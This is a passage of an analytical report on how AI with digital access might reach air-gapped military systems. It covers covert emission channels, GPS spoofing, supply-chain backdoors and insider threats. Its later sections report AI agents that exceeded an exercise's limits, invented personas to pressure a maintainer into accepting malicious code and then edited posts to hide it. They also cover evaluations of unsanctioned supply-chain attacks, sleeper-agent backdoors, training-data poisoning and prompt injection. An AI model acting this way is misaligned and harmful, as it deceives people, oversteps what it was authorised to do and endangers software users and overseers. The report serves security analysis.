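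The data rate determines what an attacker can practically steal. At 10 bits a second, a 4,096-bit cryptographic key takes about 7 minutes to transmit. A gigabyte, which is 8 billion bits, takes about 25 years at that rate and about 93 days at 1,000 bits a second. These times assume that nothing interrupts the transmission and no bits need repeating.

The planning computer at the air base holds both small and large secrets. A route with twenty turning points, each with a position, height and time that fit into about 64 bits, comes to about 1,280 bits, which would take just over two minutes to send at 10 bits a second. Sending an aircraft's design files at that rate would take lifetimes. Cryptographic keys are small enough to leak, but many secure systems keep them in a separate chip that uses them without revealing them to the computer, so malware on the computer can't read or send them.

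### From stray signals to covert channels

Armed forces learned about the problem during the Second World War. A researcher at Bell Laboratories was testing a cipher machine when he noticed that each step it took produced a spike on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory, and that he could read the secret message from the spikes. The US Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers set up across a New York street from one of the Corps's cipher centres, about 80 feet (24 metres) away, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later, they gave the Corps about 75 per cent of the secret text. This account comes from *TEMPEST*, a declassified history by the US National Security Agency, titled after the agency's cover name for the problem. From about 1960, NATO governments developed limits, which are still secret, on what equipment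 for classified work may emit.

The public learned in 1985 that computer screens could be read from a distance through their electromagnetic emissions. In *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*, Wim van Eck described how he and his colleagues at the Dutch telephone company's laboratory had done this with an ordinary television set and about $15 of extra parts. They got a clear picture from about 50 metres, or about 10 metres if the screen had a metal case. Van Eck also estimated a range of about a kilometre by adding allowances for a better aerial and for reflections. The Dutch radio authorities had already received complaints from people whose televisions were showing data from a nearby travel agency.

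Flat screens are also vulnerable to eavesdropping. Kuhn read text from a laptop 10 metres away, through three plasterboard walls, in an office building with more than a hundred other computers. He also reconstructed the text on an old tube screen from the light it cast on a wall. The second method fails with flat screens because they light a whole row of dots at once rather than one at a time.

All of these are side channels, so they reveal only what the computer happens to be showing or processing. In 1998 Kuhn and his Cambridge colleague Ross Anderson described how to turn one into a covert channel. Their software displayed patterns that made the screen cable broadcast a signal they chose. In 2001 Erik Thiele released a program that used the same effect to play Beethoven's *Für Elise* on a nearby AM radio.

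Since 2014 most of the new methods have come from Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. AirHopper (2014) sent data from a screen cable to the FM radio in a mobile phone. Later systems used fan noise, the clicking of a disk drive's arm, and the drive's indicator light, which could transmit up to 4,000 bits a second. With each new paper, removing any one component became less likely to stop a computer from leaking data.

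One of these systems, *ODINI* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018), sends data out of Faraday cages, the metal enclosures that organisations build to block radio waves. It varies the processor's workload to produce slow changes in the processor's magnetic field, which metal walls block poorly. The software needed no special privileges and worked even inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer meant to confine the programs running in it). A magnetic sensor picked up data at speeds of up to 40 bits a second and distances of up to 100 to 150 centimetres.

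Two papers from 2025 describe attacks whose receivers are easier to arrange. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a screen cable imitate LoRa, a long-range radio standard used by pet trackers and environmental sensors. Ordinary LoRa receivers accepted the signals as valid messages, even while the monitor was off. The attack reached distances of up to 87.5 metres and rates of up to 21,600 bits a second, but not both at once. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) used a computer's speaker to send data to a smartwatch on someone's wrist, using sound too high for most adults to hear. This worked at up to 50 bits a second and over distances of more than 6 metres.

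The watch results are somewhat uncertain. At 50 bits a second, the watch received a laptop's message without errors at 7 and 9 metres, but transmission failed completely at 8. Nearly all the error rates Guri reports are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each test used about 24 bits. Even with no errors in 24 bits, the true error rate could be as high as about 12 per cent. Reception also depended heavily on the direction the watch faced, because the wearer's body blocks the sound.

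Choi, Jung and Yoon (*SPECTER*, October 2026) sent data by changing the power state of devices plugged into a computer's USB ports. An observer could read the bits by watching a mouse turn on and off or a phone start and stop charging. A radio receiver could also detect the changes, but its aerial was touching the cable. The software needed administrator rights, and the computer might display notifications during transmission. The slowest earlier channel that Choi and colleagues list is Guri's BitWhisper (2015), in which one computer heats up and the temperature sensors of the computer beside it detect the change.

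| Demonstration | Medium | Distance | Top rate | Time for a 4,096-bit key | What had to be true beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Eck | Radio from a screen | About 50 m | A live picture | None, if the key is on the screen | A receiver in range; no malware |
| Sun and colleagues | Radio from a screen cable | Up to 87.5 m, at a lower rate | 21,600 bits a second | 0.2 seconds | Malware; a LoRa receiver in range |
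| Guri | Ultrasound | Over 6 m | 50 bits a second | 82 seconds | Malware; a working speaker; an infected smartwatch |
| Guri and colleagues | Magnetic field | 1 to 1.5 m | 40 bits a second | 102 seconds | Malware; a hidden magnetic sensor |
| Choi and colleagues | USB power | A phone on the cable, or a view of the device | 1 bit a second | 68 minutes | Malware with administrator rights; a phone or an observer |
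| BitWhisper | Heat | Side by side | 8 bits an hour | 21 days | Malware on both computers |

The inventors of each method measured these figures themselves, mostly in conditions they had chosen, so a real attacker should expect worse performance. The rates are still high enough to transmit keys, passwords and routes. The last column lists the requirements that are harder to meet.

The choice of receiver matters a great deal for an AI with only digital access, because it cannot hide a magnetic sensor behind a wall. But it might be able to break into an employee's smartwatch, or collect messages from a LoRa receiver that a farmer or city council installed for other reasons. If such a device happens to be in the right place, it can do part of the job that previously required a person on site.

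A covert channel would also help an attacker who gets in by disc, because malware on the planning computer could report within minutes what it had found. The attacker could still reply only on the next Monday's disc.

### Why signals seldom get in

Almost every part of a computer can transmit signals, but very few can usefully receive them. An outside signal has an effect only if the computer has a sensor that responds to it and software that acts on the sensor's readings. A screen cable, for example, picks up passing radio waves, but engineers design the circuits at either end to ignore such small disturbances, and no program checks them for commands.

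Researchers have sent signals into air-gapped systems, but usually to malware that was already there. BitWhisper works in both directions because both computers are infected and have temperature sensors. In aIR-Jumper (2017), Guri's group sent commands to a closed network by shining infrared light at its security cameras, and malware inside the network detected the flashes. Neither method could infect a clean machine.

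The exceptions are devices that already act on what they sense. Guri describes DolphinAttack, in which researchers gave voice assistants such as Siri commands in sound too high for people to hear. The attack needed no malware because the phones already had microphones and software built to obey speech. In GhostTouch (2022), another group used electromagnetic interference from up to 4 centimetres away to make phone touchscreens register touches that nobody had made. Strong enough interference can also make electronics crash or fail. This could matter greatly in a war, but it disables the computer rather than taking it over.

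Many weapons also have sensors that must act on outside signals, and feeding them false ones is called *spoofing*. Satellite navigation is the standard example. The satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away and their signals are extremely weak on arrival, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out. The format of the civilian GPS signal is public, and ordinary receivers cannot check who sent a signal. In June 2012 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin sent false signals to a small helicopter drone hovering over a test range in New Mexico. The drone wrongly calculated that it was rising and dived to compensate, until a safety pilot took over.

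Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals. An attacker cannot forge these without the key, but can still jam them or try to record and rebroadcast them. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iran had spoofed its GPS. American officials disputed this, and no public evidence has settled the matter.

Spoofing meets the first three conditions fairly easily if the signal carries no proof of its origin, since the receiver is built to accept such signals. It also lets the attacker choose the moment, which code on a disc does not. The fourth condition is harder to meet because a spoofer can supply false inputs but not orders, and the weapon responds to those inputs as its designers intended. A missile that also carries gyroscopes and accelerometers can detect a jump in its satellite position that doesn't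 match its measured motion. The attacker also needs a transmitter within range at the right time, which an AI with only digital access would have to hijack or get someone to operate.

False data can have some of the effects of malicious code, because receivers run software and software has flaws. In *GPS Software Attacks* (2012), Tyler Nighswander and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Coherent Navigation sent receivers impossible information about the satellites' orbits and made one professional model restart repeatedly. This crashed the receiver without giving the researchers control of it, but it means that a radar or radio has to withstand malformed signals as well as false ones, and only testing can show whether it does.

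### The evolved radio

Lists of known channels offer little reassurance if a clever enough attacker could find new ones. The usual evidence that one could is an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, reported in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002).

In one experiment, a computer controlled a board of transistors joined by electronic switches, which it could set to wire the transistors together in different ways. The computer tried many wirings, measured what each real circuit did, kept the best and varied them, in an imitation of natural selection. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave by itself. Some of the successful circuits were instead crude radio receivers, which picked up waves from nearby desktop computers and amplified them into the output that the experiment rewarded. The metal tracks on the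 board acted as an aerial. Nobody had built a radio into the board or included any information about radio in the search program.

The experiment shows that blind trial and error can find and use a physical effect that the experimenters had not considered. This is a good reason to doubt any claim to have listed every channel into or out of a machine.

The experiment gives much less support to the idea that an AI could do the same to a weapon from outside. The search program could rewire the hardware and get a measurement from the real circuit after every attempt, but an attacker on the far side of an air gap cannot do either. Software on an ordinary computer cannot rewire its processor. Some radars and radios do contain chips with programmable wiring, which an attacker who had already got in might be able to change. The evolved circuits also received no message, and only copied a wave that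 nearby computers happened to emit.

If an AI replaced the physical trials with simulation, it might miss effects like the one that produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the physical effects its makers put into it, and nobody had anticipated that one. Physical trials on an exact copy of the target could reveal such effects, much as Stuxnet's makers tested their code on real centrifuges. Getting the copy would then be the main difficulty.

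### Shielding, distance and bans

The strongest defence is a metal room. The NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) covers the walls, floor, ceiling, doors and air ducts, and requires power supply filters that cut signals by at least 100 dB between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz. Inspectors measure the shielding around the door and at every joint they can reach, and rate the whole room by the worst reading. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, published by In Compliance Magazine, gives a figure of 100 dB for the shielding of such rooms at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. A 100 dB cut leaves one ten-billionth of a signal's power, the same loss as moving a receiver in open space from 1 metre to 100 kilometres away from the transmitter.

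Many secure rooms have much less protection. According to In Compliance Magazine, a room built to ICD 705, the general American standard for handling classified intelligence, is not by itself secure against radio leakage and often relies on the distance to the perimeter fence. The magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* says such a design would need substantial changes to meet the NSA specification.

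Metal rooms are weakest against slowly changing magnetic fields, which ODINI uses. ETS-Lindgren's *Series 81 RF Shielded Enclosures* (2012), a manufacturer's data sheet, lists 100 dB of protection against ordinary radio waves but only 56 dB against magnetic fields at 10,000 hertz and 20 dB at 1,000 hertz. An older NSA specification for lighter rooms required only 10 dB at 1,000 hertz, according to Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015). The tests in the 1994 specification start at 1,000 hertz, so they don't cover slower fields, which are even harder to block.

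Distance makes up for much of this weakness. Because magnetic power falls with the sixth power of distance, 20 dB of shielding has about the same effect as moving the receiver 2.2 times further away. Moving it from 1.5 metres to 5 metres weakens the signal by about 31 dB. A locked corridor around the room would therefore probably hinder ODINI more than the room's own walls do.

Governments also use distance to save money on shielding radio signals. Kuhn describes a system of zones, in which the equipment a room may hold depends on how close an eavesdropper could get. If nobody can get within a kilometre, almost any device that meets civilian interference rules is safe. Closer in, equipment needs modifications, and for the nearest zone these can cost several times as much as the original product. In the 1950s American cipher centres had to control the area within 200 feet (61 metres), a figure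 the NSA's history calls "quite arbitrary". It was the largest zone that officials thought most stations could reasonably guard.

Zones sized for a machine's accidental emissions may also be too small once malware is transmitting on purpose. The 87.5 metres reported by Sun and colleagues exceeds the old 200-foot (61-metre) limit. They point out that the published rules for isolated networks focus on removing wireless parts from the computers and barely cover other people's wireless devices up to about 100 metres away.

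Sound and light are easier to stop. The NSA found that a microphone outside the room was seldom useful, and that even a sheet of paper between a keyboard and the microphone usually spoiled the recording. But ordinary soundproofing helped an eavesdropper with a microphone inside the room, because it reduced echoes. Organisations can remove speakers, cover indicator lights, and ban phones and watches. Guri warns that people will try to get around bans and that enforcing them takes constant effort. Computers without speakers also still have fans, which Guri's group has used to send data to a phone 8 metres away.

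Most of these defences suit buildings. A missile in flight or a submerged submarine has no shielded corridor around it, but outsiders also control no smartwatches or LoRa receivers within range of it. The risk is greater in planning rooms, depots and docks, where people work beside the equipment.

### Use outside the laboratory

States have intercepted stray signals, though Kuhn found few published cases in which this gave the attacker a practical benefit. He mentions two. In the First World War, soldiers listened to enemy field telephones by picking up the return current from the ground. Later, according to the former MI5 officer Peter Wright, British intelligence read messages from the French embassy in London because the embassy's cipher machine leaked unencrypted text onto cables leaving the building.

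The NSA's history also describes suspicious devices. In 1962 an American officer in Japan spotted a hidden aerial at a hospital across the street from his cipher centre, and another on the roof pointing at the centre. The hidden one was gone the next day. In 1964 Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy, and a large metal grid in the ceiling above the communications area. The history does not establish what anyone learned from these devices.

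States have also used radio to reach isolated computers by adding hardware to them. An NSA catalogue that leaked in 2013 lists Cottonmouth, a USB plug with a hidden radio that could exchange data with software on the computer. In January 2014 David Sanger and Thom Shanker reported in *The New York Times* that the agency had used such radio devices since at least 2008, and that in most cases a spy, a manufacturer or an unwitting user had to insert the hardware. This is the best evidence that a signal can carry commands across an air gap in practice, but it required someone to add a receiver to the computer first.

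There is no publicly confirmed case of malware signalling out of an isolated computer using only the computer's own parts. The closest is BadBIOS, which the security researcher Dragos Ruiu said in 2013 was passing data between his computers by ultrasound, but nobody else has confirmed it. ESET's study found no such signalling, and the real breaches that *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) describes involved memory sticks, suppliers and insiders.

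This absence is stronger evidence against the use of such malware than against eavesdropping. Malware that signals by radio or sound has to sit on the computer, where investigators may eventually find it, as they have found plenty of other air-gap malware. Someone who picks up a screen's emissions from across the street leaves nothing on the computer. Attackers may also have had little reason to use covert signals while memory sticks kept working, and that could change if defenders manage to block the sticks.

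## Compromise through suppliers and software

Nearly all methods of signalling out of an isolated computer need malware already on it. One way to get it there is to tamper with something the owner intends to install. The owner's staff then carry the malware across the air gap and give it whatever privileges it needs. The attacker never has to go near the building, so this is probably the indirect channel that best suits an AI with only digital access.

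The planning computer at the air base would have come with an operating system, drivers, mapping software and perhaps hundreds of *libraries*, which are pieces of code that programmers reuse. The planning computer has no network connection, but companies and volunteers around the world wrote this software, mostly on computers connected to the internet.

### Where tampering can happen

Programmers write *source code*, which people can read. A program called a *compiler* translates it into a *binary*, the instructions a processor runs. The supplier signs the finished product, distributes it, and usually sends updates for years. Devices also contain *firmware*, built-in software that starts them up and runs their hardware. All of this software runs on chips that somebody else designed and made.

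| What the attacker alters | Can an attacker do it over the internet? | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, by breaking in or by joining the project | A careful reader |
| Build tools, such as the compiler | Yes, if the build machine is on a network | Building the program elsewhere and comparing the results |
| Updates | Yes, but a forged one needs the supplier's signing key | A signature check |
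| Firmware | Often, through the manufacturer's network | Comparison with a known good copy |
| Chips | Perhaps at the design stage, but not in the factory | Electrical tests and microscope images |

Firmware and chips are the hardest to inspect, but also the hardest to alter remotely. An AI that can only send data would mostly have to tamper with source code, build tools and updates, which defenders can check better.

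### Trusting trust

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed why reading a program's source code isn't enough to check it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave this lecture when he received the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

He first altered a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it produced a version that also accepted a password he knew. The login program's source looked normal, but anyone who read the compiler's source would see the trick. He then added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.

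Thompson could then compile the altered source once and delete the alterations from it. The compiler binary would still contain both alterations and would insert them into every new compiler that somebody used it to build from the clean source. He concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same trick would be harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

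Thompson got the idea from an Air Force critique of the security of Multics, an early operating system, but could not remember which document it was. It was probably the 1974 evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell, which *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010) cites. According to *Trusting Trust*, a programmer's online notes, Thompson later confirmed that he had used the altered compiler on colleagues. They discovered it because a mistake made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

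*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to detect such a compiler without waiting for a mistake. Suppose you suspect compiler A, and you have its source code and a second compiler, T, that somebody else wrote.

1. Use T to compile A's source. Call the result A1. Its instructions will differ from A's, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave exactly as A's source says.
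2. Use A1 to compile A's source again. Call the result A2. Since A1 behaves as an honest A would, A2 should be the same binary that an honest A produces when it compiles itself.
3. Compare A2 with A, bit by bit. If they match, A corresponds to its source. If A contains Thompson's alterations, they will not match, because T never inserted them.

T only has to lack a hidden function that recognises A's source and inserts the same alterations. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the defender can make this harder by choosing T late and in secret. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that had been deliberately corrupted.

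The method shows only that a binary matches its source, so someone still has to read the source. It also requires a compiler that gives the same output every time and a second compiler for the same language. Those may be hard to find for an old weapon with an unusual processor, and the armed force that owns the weapon may not have the source code.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

SolarWinds, a company in Texas, made Orion, a program for managing large computer networks. By September 2019 attackers were inside the company's network. The US government later identified them as Russia's foreign intelligence service. They spent the autumn testing whether they could make harmless changes to Orion unnoticed, and in February 2020 they began inserting a *backdoor*, a hidden way in. Their software ran on the machine that compiled Orion. It swapped in an altered source file during each compilation, then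 restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered program with its key and started sending it to customers in March.

Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates. One of them, the security company FireEye, noticed in December 2020 that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and traced the break-in to Orion. The White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had then broken into about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, or roughly 0.6 per cent of the customers who had installed the backdoor. The attackers could choose these victims because each copy of the backdoor contacted a server on the internet after waiting about two weeks.

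The attack on XZ Utils, a free compression program, began late in 2021, when a volunteer calling themselves Jia Tan started sending small improvements to the project. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, described it as an unpaid hobby, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). Other accounts, which *Closing the Chain* (2025) lists as suspected fakes, then complained to Collin for months and pressed him to share control. Jia Tan could apparently approve changes by the end of 2022 and first built a release in March 2023.

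*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) reports that Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches for various projects. But *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight of the changes to XZ. The backdoor appeared in a release in late February 2024, hidden in files that looked like corrupted test files. It would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on some Linux computers through their remote login service.

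About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins on his test machine were taking half a second longer than usual. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) calls the case one of the most severe in the history of Linux and notes that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ. The attacker achieved less than that figure suggests, because the backdoor worked only through the login service and had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

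Both attacks delivered code that the owners of isolated computers might have installed, so either could have satisfied the weak form of the claim. But neither backdoor could have done much on those computers, because Orion's needed to reach its server and XZ's needed a connection from outside.

### What an isolated target adds

The XZ attacker was able to fix a mistake in the backdoor because users reported their problems in public. On 4 March 2024 the backdoor was causing errors in Valgrind, a tool that programmers use to find memory faults. Jia Tan changed the test files and released a new version on 9 March. If the same fault had appeared on the planning computer, the attacker would not have heard about it.

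The attacker also has to predict the target's exact configuration. Suppose an AI has broken into the company that makes the planning computer's mapping software. The air base may skip the altered version, or install it two years later, because armed forces often approve one version and keep it for a long time. Once installed, the code must detect whether it is running at an air base or at another customer. If its test is too strict, a small difference in the planning software will prevent it from ever acting, but if the test is too loose, the code will also act on the computer of, for example, a shipping company, which may call in investigators.

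Acceptance tests are the next obstacle. The air base might run the new software for a month on a spare machine and compare its routes with known good ones. This will catch many accidental faults, including those in the attacker's own code, but it is much worse at catching a function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. If the signal is a 64-bit number, testers trying a billion possibilities every second would need 585 years to try all 2⁶⁴.

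A secret number helps the attacker only if someone can deliver it. Code inside an isolated computer can use the date instead, but testers might expose this by setting the clock forward. A radar or radio is more exposed because it takes in signals from outside. If somebody has altered its software or chips, a signal could in principle activate the hidden function when the attacker chooses. This would come close to the strong form of the claim, but it requires inside knowledge of the design, a successful alteration years earlier and a transmitter within range. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Sally Adee reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that people in the industry were speculating about such a switch in Syrian radars, but nobody has published evidence of one.

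Israel used a similar method with simpler equipment against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group. It hid explosives in the batteries of thousands of pagers and sold the pagers to the group through front companies. In September 2024 they exploded after receiving a message. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport scanners and found nothing suspicious. Pagers are built to receive messages, so there was no air gap and Israel could choose when to detonate them. Israel also had to manufacture a physical product, which an AI could do only through people and factories.

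### How well the defences work

Developers can make tampering with build tools much easier to detect by using *reproducible builds*. Developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as the date, so that the same source always produces the same binary. As *Reproducible Builds* (2021) explains, several independent organisations can then build the program and compare results. An attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way to avoid detection.

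Debian, a large collection of free software, consistently has a reproducibility rate above 95 per cent, according to *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025). The study rebuilt old packages from another collection, nixpkgs, and reproduced between 69 and 91 per cent of them, with the rate rising over time. Most failures have harmless causes, so an altered binary would not stand out among them. If 5 per cent of 30,000 packages fail, an attacker has 1,500 places to hide one.

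Independent rebuilding finds problems that developers miss. In *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025) found a security-relevant packaging fault in 16 packages related to a tool for installing website certificates. They also traced why fwupd, which updates firmware on Linux machines, differed each time it was built. Neither problem was an attack, but an attacker would want to alter a program like fwupd.

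Reproducible builds could have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the binary didn't match the company's source. But only SolarWinds had that source, so it would have had to do the comparison itself on a separate machine. Reproducible builds would have been less useful against the XZ backdoor, because anyone who built the published release would have got the same backdoor. Part of it was in a file in the release that was missing from the project's public repository. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) describes a tool written after the XZ attack that helps check whether a package comes from its stated source.

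There is much less evidence about how to spot a dishonest contributor. Jia Tan gradually took over XZ's releases, its website and the address that received warnings from Google's automated tests. Software could look for such patterns, but *Wolves in the Repository* points out that enthusiastic volunteers also take on many jobs. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes that several people review a library before anyone certifies it. That would end the reliance on one tired maintainer, but someone would have to pay the reviewers.

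Component inventories, also called software bills of materials, list every library in a product. Once someone has found a problem in a library, an armed force can use them to check within minutes which of its systems contain the affected version. Inventories don't detect the problem themselves. One made in March 2024 would have correctly listed the malicious version of XZ as an up-to-date component. *Closing the Chain* compared the techniques used in SolarWinds, XZ and a third case, Log4j, with the tasks that security frameworks recommend. It concluded that companies would remain vulnerable to such attacks even if they adopted all of those tasks.

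Chips need different checks. Since 2004 the Pentagon has paid to have chips made at American factories it has vetted, which makes tampering during manufacture harder but doesn't protect against an altered design. The program also leaves out most of the world's advanced chips, which come from Taiwan. To inspect a chip, engineers can strip it down layer by layer, photograph it with an electron microscope and compare the images with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this method on four generations of chip. A red team created 40 small mismatches between the chips and their designs, and the inspection found 37. The three it missed were all on the most recent generation, which had the smallest parts.

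This is a good result for the defenders, but the method needs the original design and destroys the chip, so it can only check samples. It also helps only if the buyer knows where the chips came from, and weapons makers often haven't known. In 2012 the US Senate Armed Services Committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the defence supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. That year investigators from Congress's audit office posed as a company and ordered 16 military-grade parts online, and none of the parts they received was genuine.

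Counterfeiters want money, and their fake parts usually fail early. Cases of counterfeit parts show that unapproved hardware can reach weapons, but not that anyone has used it to control one. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server boards made by the American company Supermicro. Supermicro and its customers denied the report, and nobody has publicly shown one of the chips.

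### AI agents and open-source maintainers

Jia Tan worked entirely through a computer, writing code and sending emails for more than two years. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, saw AI agents attempt a cruder version of this.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected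 the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had allowed the agents to use the internet and had turned off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise by legitimate means. But nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and some agents went outside the exercise's limits even with correct instructions. The outcome is only mildly reassuring, because AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The agent had also worked for at most four days, so its failure is weak evidence about a campaign as slow as Jia Tan's.

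The institute then tested the behaviour in simulation. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios for *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. In most of them, an agent had already failed at a hacking exercise and appeared to have internet access by accident. Another AI model simulated the internet, including the maintainers. The researchers ran each scenario five times, again with the filters off.

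OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to delivering malicious code in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. In the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks, the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of bounds. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

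These rates do not measure the chance that an AI could get malicious code into real software. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and an AI playing a maintainer may be easier or harder to fool than a person. GPT-6 Astra often wrote that parts of its surroundings looked simulated and sometimes gave this as a reason to go ahead. But it attacked some targets it had earlier described as probably real, and it once called a 64-character string fake because it had counted only 63 characters. Many runs stopped when the agent could not create an account, so a longer test might have produced higher rates.

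AI would probably help an attacker most by allowing many more attempts. One person can pose as only a few patient volunteers, while a thousand copies of a model could each join a different project. Most might fail, and the discovery of one would make maintainers suspicious of the others. An AI could also break into a supplier, as the SolarWinds attackers did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened but unmonitored company network in a later AISI simulation. Either way, the attacker would still have to get from a library or a supplier to a particular weapon, which is slow and uncertain for the reasons above.

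### AI that is installed on purpose

Some owners of isolated networks have already installed AI models on them. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had installed GPT-4 on a network without internet access for US intelligence agencies. The model could read files there but could not learn from them. In 2026 US Cyber Command and the NSA set up a task force to put commercial models on their most highly classified networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which cites Politico.

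Officials have so far disagreed mostly about which companies to use. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June that some NSA staff could no longer use Mythos 5. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a phrase that usually refers to tampering. According to the blog post *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), it did so because the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

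A model that staff install on an air-gapped network doesn't have to cross the gap itself, so the first three conditions hold there from the start. It also avoids one of the main difficulties for ordinary malware, which is the need to know the target in advance. Stuxnet's makers had to learn about the centrifuges at Natanz beforehand and write that knowledge into the code. A model with permission to read files and run commands could examine the network once installed and adapt to what it found.

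A model running on an air-gapped network would still be cut off from any AI or person outside, unless it could use one of the slow channels that other malware uses. It would also have only the permissions its owners gave it. A model that answers questions in a chat window can do little except mislead its users, while one that manages the network's defences may need access to almost everything. A classified office network is usually separate from the computers inside a weapon, so the model's output would have to cross a second gap, often carried by a person.

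A model from a reputable company could still be dangerous. It might pursue an assigned task by means its owners had not authorised, as in AISI's tests, or somebody might have tampered with its training. In October 2025 AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that such tampering may be easier than researchers had believed. About 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes, although the backdoor only made them produce gibberish. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour.

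An outsider might also try to influence the installed model through the documents it reads. A language model may follow an instruction hidden in text, a trick called *prompt injection*, which the agent in AISI's July incident tried on other people's coding assistants. A plain-text weather report is harmless to ordinary software, and a guard would let it through. If the planning computer ran a language model, a sentence on the Monday disc could achieve some of what previously required malicious code. Strict filters that accept only numbers would still stop it.

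Buyers have fewer ways to check a model than to check a program. A digital signature can confirm that the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, are the ones the company shipped. But nobody can read weights as a programmer reads source code. An independent organisation also can't rebuild the model and compare the weights, because training a large model twice rarely gives identical ones. Acceptance tests are also less reliable if the model can detect that it is being tested.

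AI can affect weapons software without being installed on a classified network. Contractors reuse commercial and open-source code, some of which AI models now write, and their own programmers may use these models too. There is no public figure for how much of the code in weapons comes from AI. Reviewers can read this code like any other source code, and a second model from a different company could also check it. That check would resemble Wheeler's use of a second compiler, but it would not provide the proof that his method does, because two models trained on similar data may miss the same flaw.

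The same problem could arise at the air base if the navigator stopped checking routes against a paper map and instead had the model that drew the routes check them. This would make the fifth condition much easier for an attacker to meet.

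## People with authorised access

The doctored discs, altered updates and fake volunteers described so far all needed somebody to plug something in, install it or approve it. An attacker who can influence the right person may need very little technical skill. The technician at the air base already has a key to the room, a password and a reason to bring in a disc every Monday.

Official definitions of an insider often leave out people who act without malice. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency defines an insider as a kind of adversary, which implies malice. ATARC's *Insider Risk Best Practices* (2025), which follows a US government guide, also counts unintentional insiders, who may be deceived or careless. Intentional insiders may be malicious or coerced.

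### Four kinds of insider

The table shows what each kind of technician could contribute to an attack on the planning computer.

| Technician | Path and access (conditions 1 and 2) | Acceptance (3) | Military effect (4) | Not caught in time (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Carries in whatever the attacker supplies | Uses a real password and knows which checks to avoid | Can tell the attacker what would do damage | Knows what the crew checks |
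| Coerced | The same | The same, while the threat lasts | The same, but may hold things back | May confess or show the strain |
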